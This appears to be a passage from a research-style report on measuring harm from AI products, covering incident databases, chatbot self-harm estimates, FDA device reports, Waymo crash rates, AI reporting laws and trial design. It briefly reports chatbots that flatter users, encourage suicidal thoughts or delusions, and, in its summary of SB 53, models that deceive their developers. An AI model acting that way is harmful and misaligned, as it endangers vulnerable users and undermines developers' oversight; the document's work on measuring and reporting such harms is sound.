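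The researchers tested how much this matters by simulating complaints from 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They looked for groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints when applicants with healthy finances complained most, and 403 when those with the worst finances did. In both cases, the first group it flagged had a true risk about 1.7 times the average. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and mostly unjustified complaints, it stopped after an average of 271 complaints and flagged groups whose true risk was only 1.05 times the average.

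A chatbot regulator could run the same test if companies disclosed their users' ages. In Chung and colleagues' collection, 21 of the 57 articles that gave an age (37%) were about minors. If minors were 10% of chatbot users, their share of the articles would be 3.7 times their share of users. But if newspapers were a little over five times as likely to cover a case involving a minor as one involving an adult, that alone would explain the excess.

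### More harm, or more use?

Two public databases collect news about harm from AI of every kind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them into incidents. It had 1,460 incidents when the paper was written, and just 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly have led to harm.

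The OECD monitor is larger partly because it can count the same event several times. It groups stories within a four-day window, so it may count a death in March and a lawsuit about it in June as two incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries, which came down to three cases after they removed duplicates and general articles.

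The true number is probably much higher than three. Before a case enters a database, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and report it, and the database has to pick it up and accept it. If only half of the cases that reached each of these six steps passed it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

A rising count of reports can mean that more people are using AI, that AI has become more harmful, or that journalists are paying more attention. To separate these explanations, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. Their main example concerns American conversations in which users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year a chatbot encourages such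 thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them.

They then estimate the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure in two periods, and grade the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Tier 2 combines several indirect sources. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the evidence is tier 4 and the researchers give no estimate. They gave none for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies, for example, because the counts of data breaches were too noisy to show a trend and no public source recorded the number of attacks.

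News databases supply a minimum for the harm estimate, but this minimum needs careful interpretation. For the self-harm question, a language model found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Almost all of these events came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Only six of the 12 entries described individual people.

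The main estimates are therefore tier 2. The researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who are American and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. Finally, they estimated from OpenAI's tests that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October:

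| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired share | 60% | 33% |

Undesired conversations rose by about two-thirds, but relevant conversations tripled, so the rate per relevant conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "Mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. When both grow, they call it "Escalating". When exposure falls, the label is "Concentrating" if harm per exposure rises and "Receding" if it falls too.

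The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying relevant conversations by the undesired share, so dividing harm by relevant conversations gives the average of OpenAI's undesired shares (60%, 20% and 8%), weighted by chatbot use in each period. If the 0.15% were 0.3% throughout, both counts would double and the rate would stay the same.

The counts of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, because they are based on failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests rather than from ordinary conversations. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, there would have been 240,000 undesired conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by nearly half. Neither set of counts measures how many people were harmed.

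Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot is another large assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. If all chatbots had a 60% failure rate in 2024 and only ChatGPT, with 65% of relevant conversations in 2025, improved, the overall rate would still have fallen, but only to 43%, and there would have been 5.1 million undesired conversations instead of 4 million. The overall rate would have risen slightly, to 62%, if other chatbots had handled half of these conversations, more than their web traffic suggests, and failed in 90% of them. This is plausible for apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers and is designed to agree with them.

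Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". They assume that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then draw random values from these ranges and classify each result. By their formulas, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. Because the direction is uncertain, they reduce the weights of all the trajectories until they add up to the difference between those two figures, about 68%, and assign the rest to "Unclassifiable". If their assumptions were right, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation would be about 82%, not 58.6%.

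The weight on "Mitigating" depends heavily on those assumptions. It would fall to about 39% if the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 2. The computer also drew harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, they overestimated both, and the error cancels out of the rate. Accounting for this with the original factors would raise the weight to about 80%. Neither calculation covers the possibility that OpenAI's tests are a poor guide to real conversations.

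### Designing a reporting system for AI

Better data would have to come from companies and users rather than newspapers. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that the US government should set up a system to collect adverse-event reports. Testing before release can't anticipate everything that happens in real use, and companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards. The brief compares AI with social media, where companies had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers learned about them from crises. It suggests starting small and expanding, without necessarily creating a new agency.

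In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list what an adverse-event reporting system would have to specify: which events to report, what information to include, who reports, how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for milder ones. They argue that a broad mandate could discourage people from taking part or flood the system with poor reports.

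The voluntary reports would be useful because they would include ordinary complaints, which the reporting odds ratio needs for comparison. Suppose a database contained only suicides and psychoses, with 20 of each for one chatbot and 10 of each for another, equally popular one. The ratio for suicide would be (20/20)/(10/10), or 1, although the first chatbot had twice as many suicides. Reports of lost sleep or bad advice would reveal the difference, unless the first chatbot also had twice as many of those. To detect the difference in that case, the regulator would need to know how many people used each chatbot. Companies could submit those numbers every month with their reports.

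The form could be short. The four items on a drug report would be enough to open a case, but an assessor would also need the model version, the dates of use and, if the user or family agreed, the full transcript. The most useful extra question might be what else was happening in the person's life at the time, since few of the published cases report this.

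## Reporting systems already in force: medical devices, driverless cars and AI laws

Some makers of AI products already have to file reports of this kind. American rules cover AI in medical devices and cars, and the European Union, California and New York have more recently passed laws aimed at AI companies.

| System | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Public? | Denominator? |
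|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Death, serious injury, or (for manufacturers) a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers, 5 in urgent cases | Yes | No |
| US automated driving | Manufacturers and operators | A crash with the system in use up to 30 seconds beforehand | 5 days if severe, otherwise monthly | Yes, minus confidential details | No, but Waymo publishes its miles |
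| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the systems' providers | A "serious incident", such as a death | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | No | No |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The models' providers | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only a yearly summary | No |
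| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No single event, since operators report a yearly total of crisis referrals | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes | No |

### AI in medical devices

Reports of problems with medical devices in the US go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. Doctors and patients may also submit reports but don't have to, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains.

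*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). The four largest product categories in the paper's table add up to 82%, which doesn't support the statement in its text that more than 98% of events came from fewer than five devices.

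Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 52 of 903 devices in MAUDE, or about 6%. The other 94% might be safe, but they might also have few users, or users who don't notice the software's mistakes.

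Recalls offer a rough check on these reports. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of Ren and colleagues' 903 devices. Only 14 of those appeared in MAUDE, another seven appeared only in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 appeared in neither source. The reports do contain some information, since manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices in MAUDE and about 3% of the others. But a recall can itself prompt people to file reports, which may explain part of that difference.

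The reports also lack basic details. Babic and colleagues found that the date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and that the location was missing from all of the AI reports. Location is especially useful for AI because software trained on patients in one place may do worse on patients elsewhere.

Even a complete report may not show whether the device was at fault. Two of the 943 MAUDE reports described deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. One family said the death was unrelated to the monitor, and the other described many health problems and had no reason to suspect it. Both deaths were adverse events but probably not adverse reactions. Babic and colleagues consider them misclassified, because the FDA reserves the "death" category for cases in which the device may have played a part. In another case, a heart scan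 analysis missed a patient's disease, and the company traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. Many reports involve no injury. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm.

A more basic problem is that some AI failures can't be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's diagnosis could show that the device is badly wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of having a disease may still be healthy. Somebody has to compare all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. The same applies to a chatbot that makes its users slightly lonelier, since hardly any of them would have an event to report.

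The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the database's reports to calculate rates, track those rates over time or compare devices.

### The FDA and chatbot therapists

These rules apply only to medical devices. Whether a product counts as one depends mainly on whether its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so a crisis involving ChatGPT doesn't require a device report, however many people use it as a therapist. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

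The FDA has started to consider what it would want from a prescription chatbot for depression. Its digital health advisers discussed a hypothetical one for adults in November 2025. The chair explained that they would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers wanted monitoring after release to mirror the evidence collected before it, and suggested tracking patients' symptoms and how much they use the product. They also doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, makes a good comparison group.

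In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights a question about whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might rerun their benchmark tests periodically, or have clinicians review a sample of conversations. Patients with rare diseases already face a similar trade-off, because few people take an orphan medicine before regulators approve it. The trade-off is reasonable only if the monitoring works, and MAUDE's record with AI is not encouraging. Reviewing sampled conversations would be an improvement, because the reviewers would know how many they had read.

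None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early input, and the comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets a few companies treat patients without prior authorization. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. Clinicians review the sessions and receive safety alerts in real time, and the company will collect data on outcomes and safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Because patients have to enroll, Limbic will know how many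 people use the agent, a denominator that MAUDE lacks, though it would still need a comparison group. SonderMind's app is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, so its data will include few of the patients psychiatrists worry about most.

### Crashes per million miles

America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The requirement covers fully automated cars and cars with driver assistance, in which a person must stay ready to steer. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag inflates, or if the car hits a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian. They must count a crash if the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Without that rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed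 control back to the driver just before impact.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but it says that companies have sometimes labelled driver assistance as full automation and vice versa, which puts crashes in the wrong category. It also doesn't publish miles driven, so a company with many reports may just have many cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own mileage. Its researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers in two papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues (2024) covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, and a second paper by the same group (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Per million miles, the rates were approximately:

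| Type of crash | Miles studied | Waymo | Human drivers | Absolute difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 7.1 million | 2.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 fewer | 55% |
| Any injury | 7.1 million | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 fewer | 80% |
| Serious injury or death | 56.7 million | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.2 fewer | 85% |

As crashes get more serious, the relative reduction grows but the absolute difference shrinks. A difference of 2.2 per million miles means one fewer injury crash every 450,000 miles or so, about 34 years of driving for a typical American. This figure is equivalent to a number needed to treat (NNT), measured in miles instead of patients.

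The last row is based on about two Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is wide, from roughly 0.004 to 0.13 per million miles, but its upper end is still well below the human rate.

Miles work better as a denominator than conversations. Cars record their mileage exactly, and human drivers also cover miles, so there is a comparison group. Nobody knows how many web searches or conversations with friends a chatbot conversation replaces. Crashes are also easier to identify than chatbot harms because they happen at one moment and leave physical damage. A chatbot might contribute to a crisis over weeks and hundreds of messages, and the crisis might happen after the user has closed the app.

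### Are the human drivers a fair comparison?

But crash rates per mile depend on the type of road. Suppose human drivers have three crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of two. A driverless taxi that drives only in the city and has 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than the average human driver, even though it crashes less often than humans do on the same streets. Waymo's researchers therefore excluded freeway driving from the human figures. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, so comparisons that include those miles will need a different benchmark.

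Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 1.9 per million miles instead of 2.8, and the difference between the human and Waymo rates would fall from 2.2 to 1.3. The adjustment seems right in principle, but it makes a large part of the measured benefit depend on an estimate of unreported crashes.

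The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with worn brakes. That is appropriate for estimating what would happen if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic, but a sober 45-year-old in a new car is safer than the benchmark. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, including a separate group in newer cars. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two claims for bodily injury, compared with an expected 26 for human drivers, a 92% reduction. Compared only with drivers of recent car models, the reduction was 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The study didn't compare Waymo with careful drivers separately.

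Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote all of these studies. This is less worrying than it would be for a chatbot company, because outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, though they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

There is not yet enough data to say much about deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths in the 56.7 million miles of the larger study, and even a record of zero would have proved little. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A single crash can also change the count even if the driverless car did not cause it, much as a patient on a new drug might be hurt in an unrelated accident. In January 2025,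 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

A crash rate also leaves out harms that don't involve a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told driverless car companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). If a Waymo taxi blocks a fire engine for four minutes and someone dies in the fire, Waymo's injury rate stays the same. NHTSA plans a rule on how to assess automated driving. The rule will identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, according to the official summary published by the White House budget office (OMB).

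### What the AI laws leave out

The EU AI Act, the broadest of the AI laws, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for the most serious disruption to infrastructure.

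The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companion chatbots are not on the list as a category. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider can take even a listed system out of the high-risk tier by judging that it poses no significant risk. The provider would then also have no duty to report incidents under Article 73, although those reports could have shown whether its judgement was right.

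Article 55 is more relevant to ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days and counts mental as well as physical harm to health. Mengesha and colleagues criticize this system because the reports go to different authorities and nobody has to combine or publish them.

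The American laws on frontier models have a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report stolen or altered models and loss of control if these lead to injury or death, and models that deceive them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. If 60 people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, the developer would probably not have to report any of the deaths under either law, because each would be a separate incident with one victim.

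California's SB 243 is the only law in the table written for companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The law doesn't require operators to say how many users they have, or how many different people received the referrals.

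Take some everyday examples:

| What happens to the user | EU AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 243's yearly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies by suicide after weeks of talking about it with a chatbot | Yes, if the model plausibly led to it | No | Only any referrals the chatbot gave |
| Enters hospital with delusions that the chatbot encouraged | Probably | No | No |
| Loses their savings on the chatbot's advice | Unclear | No | No |
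| Sleeps badly and sees less of their friends | No | No | No |
| Mentions suicidal thoughts, receives a hotline number and stays well | No | No | Yes |

The SB 243 figure in the last row is flawed because it counts the times a safeguard worked but not the crises the chatbot missed. Suppose two apps each have 1,000 users in crisis. The first recognizes 900 of them and the second recognizes 100, and each app refers every user it recognizes once. The first will report 900 referrals and the second 100, and a journalist who reads the state's website could easily conclude that the second is safer. Adding the number of users would at least allow a comparison of rates, but the state would also need an estimate of how many crises each app misses.

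Other states are passing laws quickly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Despite these laws, it describes a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

### Arguments over mandatory reporting

JCOTS wants legislation to require more openness, partly because of social media, where it concludes that voluntary commitments largely failed and a lack of public data delayed action. The most practical argument for a legal duty to report is that a pattern may be visible only across companies. If four chatbot companies each learn of two users who entered hospital with similar delusions, each company may dismiss its two cases as coincidences, but a regulator with all eight would have a reason to investigate. Mandatory reports are also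 easier to compare than voluntary ones if every company must use the same case definitions. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures only because the company can't choose which serious crashes to disclose.

Privacy is a harder problem when reporting on chatbots than on cars. An investigator can learn a lot from a crash report without knowing the passenger's name, but a report on a chatbot and a suicide is of little use without the conversation, which may be the most private thing the person ever wrote. Companies would also have to search chats more thoroughly to find reportable events, and users who knew this might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. SB 243 avoids part of the problem by collecting only totals and banning personal information from the reports. A system that reports individual cases could require consent before including the transcript.

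Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from filing incident reports, just as it discourages them from publishing research. Under American device rules, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and an AI law could include the same provision. This would help only somewhat, since a plaintiff's lawyer could still use a report to show what the company knew and when. Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also give it a reason not to look for incidents. The EU tries to prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues note, the rules don't specify how to analyze the data.

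Over-reporting is also a risk. The device companies in Babic and colleagues' study reported deaths unrelated to their products, and glucose readings that were wrong because a customer had used expired test strips. With a badly chosen threshold, over-reporting would be far worse for chatbots. If OpenAI had to file a report each week on each of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, at ten minutes per report, it would need about 5,000 full-time staff. Totals are better for common events, and individual reports are better for deaths and hospital admissions. NHTSA has moved in this direction with cars. Its latest amendments removed duplicate requirements and let companies report less severe crashes monthly, which NHTSA says is meant to reduce the burden and focus on information critical to safety.

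The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. SB 53 and RAISE spare small firms by applying only to developers of the most advanced models. This limit makes sense for catastrophes, which may require a very capable model, but not for emotional harm. A small company can build a flattering companion app on another company's model and attract mostly lonely teenagers. JCOTS concludes that the risk comes from the underlying technology and design features such as flattery, whether the product is a general assistant or a companion app.

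The cost to such a company depends on what it has to report. A company whose app has 10,000 users would rarely have a death or a hospital admission to report, and it already knows how many users it has.

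## Where AI differs from a drug

In the migraine trial, everyone in the pill group took the same amount of the same drug for six months, and the manufacturer didn't change the formula during that time. One person's pill had no effect on whether anyone else fainted, and every faint happened to someone the researchers could count. Each of these conditions can fail with AI products, and each failure distorts the usual metrics in a different way.

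### How much is a dose?

An NNH for a pill applies to a specific number of milligrams a day. Minutes or messages would measure the dose of a chatbot less well, because a programmer and someone going through a divorce could each send 50 messages a day and have very different experiences. An NNH for "using ChatGPT" would average over both users.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the number needed to harm (NNH) for signs of dependency was 23 for warmer chatbots. It was also 23 for conversations about emotional subjects compared with politics, and 11 for warmer chatbots and emotional subjects combined. Minutes of use alone could not have explained these differences.

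A larger dose isn't always more harmful, either. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and attachment peaked at 0.5. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 would score 0.28. Making such a model steadily warmer would probably increase users' attachment until its warmth reached about 0.5, then reduce it.

A comparison of two groups can miss a curve like this. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. They did so most often with the moderately warm version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions didn't clearly differ on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. People chose whether to say goodbye, so this comparison is weaker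 than the randomized ones, but it suggests that very cold chatbots can upset people too.

Duration is another part of the dose. *Living with AI Companions* measured how intensively people used the app, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they revealed about themselves. On all three measures, only continued engagement was associated with lower well-being; early engagement had no clear link of its own. A single survey of current use would therefore not show whether the engagement was of the kind associated with lower well-being.

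The best way to report the dose is in words as well as numbers, for example "talking to the May version about personal problems for 20 minutes a day over three months". Trials should also test at least three levels of whatever they vary, because two levels aren't enough to show whether the effect follows a curve.

### The product changes during the study

A risk difference describes one product, but a chatbot company can replace its model in the middle of a trial. Suppose half of the participants finish before an update and the other half start after it. The old version adds 2 percentage points to the risk of insomnia, and the new one adds nothing. The trial will find an average difference of about 1 point, or an NNH of about 100. That figure is wrong for both versions, since the NNH is 50 for the old one and infinite for the new one.

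*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study and warns that companies may update a model without telling the researchers who use it. An update can also disturb the comparison group if people in it hear about the new version and start using it on their own. Kirk and colleagues avoided unannounced updates by running an openly available model, Llama 3.1, which nobody could change during the trial, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

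*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials. One emerging solution it describes is testing infrastructure that tracks versions. This would help researchers repeat a study, but most users will have moved on to a newer model by the time the results come out.

A company that makes a generic copy of a pill usually shows that the copy delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same speed, rather than repeating the original trials. A chatbot company that updates its model could similarly run the old and new versions on the same few thousand conversations and compare how often each one flatters the user or encourages a delusion. If the rates were close, the old NNH would probably still be roughly right. But nobody has shown which features of a reply predict harm as reliably as blood levels predict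 a drug's effects, so a new randomized comparison is safer for a major update. Every published NNH should include a model version and a date.

### Everyone gets a different conversation

Patients respond differently to a drug, but they all take the same pill. A chatbot writes something new for each user, so an average number needed to harm (NNH) is hard to apply to an individual. The chatbot may discourage a fantasy in one user and encourage the same fantasy in another.

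Grouping users by their conversations with the chatbot would undo the trial's randomization, because people who were already in a bad state are more likely to have dark conversations. Researchers can safely group users by anything recorded before the trial, such as age, previous illness or what they plan to use the chatbot for.

Some kinds of tailoring may matter little. Kirk and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. But the feature had no clear effect on their emotional or social health after a month. This doesn't rule out an effect over a year, or in people with delusions.

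Researchers who want to find out which features of the replies cause harm need to sample the replies carefully. A trial that tests flattery with three handwritten compliments may only measure the effect of those three. Hundreds of flattering replies drawn from real conversations would be more representative, but they may also be longer, and the length could be what affects people. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) describes this trade-off and proposes choosing the texts from a stated distribution that balances the two problems. A company that only wants to know whether its product harms people can use a simpler design and define the exposure as access to the product. The NNH is then an average over the conversations people have, and it applies to users who would have a similar mix.

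### Effects on non-users

*Interference* occurs when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. The comparison group then no longer shows what would have happened without the product.

Take an invented school with 1,000 students, of whom 10% would be lonely if nobody used a companion app. Half of them start using one and spend less time with their friends. Some of those friends are non-users, who now have fewer people to talk to at lunch:

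| | Nobody uses the app | Half the students use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| Lonely non-users | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Lonely students in total | 100 | 150 |

The app made 50 more students lonely, 30 of them users and 20 non-users, but comparing users with non-users gives only ten extra lonely students, a difference of 2 percentage points and an NNH of 50. If loneliness had risen as much among non-users as among users, the difference would have been zero. Randomly choosing which students get the app wouldn't fix this, because the students without it would still go to the same school as those with it.

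The bias can also go the other way. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and the 50 who write their applications with a chatbot get 15 of the jobs. Employers would have hired 20 people without the chatbot too, so any jobs the users gained came from the non-users. But comparing the users' 30% success rate with the non-users' 10% makes the chatbot seem to help one user in five. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social effects like those in the school from competitive effects like those in the job market, and notes that Facebook found both in experiments on how it ranks posts.

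People can affect one another through a shared decision-maker, even if none of them uses the AI. Some courts give judges a computer-generated risk score for each defendant, and a randomized trial might show the score in only half the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that if a judge's response to the scores changes with experience, earlier cases can influence the decisions in later ones.

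A simpler problem is that people in the comparison group may use the AI themselves. If a chatbot adds 2 percentage points of risk but a quarter of the comparison group uses it as much as the exposed group does, the measured difference falls to 1.5 points and the NNH rises from 50 to 67. Researchers can detect this from usage logs. They can't use logs to detect interference, where one person's AI use affects someone else, as with the lonely lunches. The best way to deal with interference is to compare whole schools, towns or courts that have little contact with one another.

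Recruiting strangers is only a partial solution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other may help each other during a study. Recruiting strangers avoids this problem, but the trial would miss any effects on the participants' friends.

### Harms without a patient

Adverse-event reports and NNHs both require a person who was harmed. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot that makes each of them 1 percentage point less likely to support a new tax. The tax loses about 200,000 votes. This could be called an NNH of 100, but nobody can tell which voters changed their minds, and those voters may be happy that they did. Any harm would be to the fairness of the election.

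Kirk and colleagues found that people who used a warmer chatbot for a month believed more strongly that AI is actually conscious than people who used a colder one, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no clear effect. No doctor would report this shift as an adverse event, and the users may not have noticed it, but the same shift across a whole country could influence laws about the treatment of AI.

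Gasiola and colleagues point out that small effects can accumulate. The risk to a person's mental health from one social media post may look negligible, but people read thousands of posts a year. For harms with no obvious unit of measurement, such as damage to democracy or the rule of law, they suggest ranking the harms by seriousness rather than giving them a price, much as a court decides that one right outweighs another in a particular case. A ranking is useful for deciding which harms to study first, but it can't show whether a harm is growing.

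The better metric for persuasion is the average shift in opinion, with its confidence interval. To measure lost skills, researchers can take the AI away at the end of a study and give both groups the same test. The *Principles and Guidelines* list loss of skills and over-reliance among the harms to specify in advance, and note that some may appear only after long use or once the tool is gone. Researchers may be able to measure a degraded information supply without studying people. For example, they could collect the top 20 search results for 500 medical questions every month and have doctors count the errors.

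### The air pollution model

Parikh and colleagues would model AI research on air pollution studies rather than drug trials. They distinguish *personal exposure*, which comes from choosing to use a chatbot, from *ambient exposure*, which comes from living in a society that uses AI. An algorithm may set a person's waiting time in an emergency department or decide their insurance claim, even if they have never opened ChatGPT. A single update can change ambient exposure for millions of people in different countries on the same day.

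They also describe four causal roles that AI can have in a study:

| Role | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Affects health | Daily use of a companion chatbot changes a teenager's risk of depression |
| Confounder | Affects both the suspected cause and the outcome | An algorithm changes both what people see on social media and how depressed they become |
| Mediator | Passes on the effect of something else | People with higher incomes buy better AI tools, which give them better health information |
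| Effect modifier | Makes another effect stronger or weaker | Good AI advice makes a doctor's inexperience matter less |

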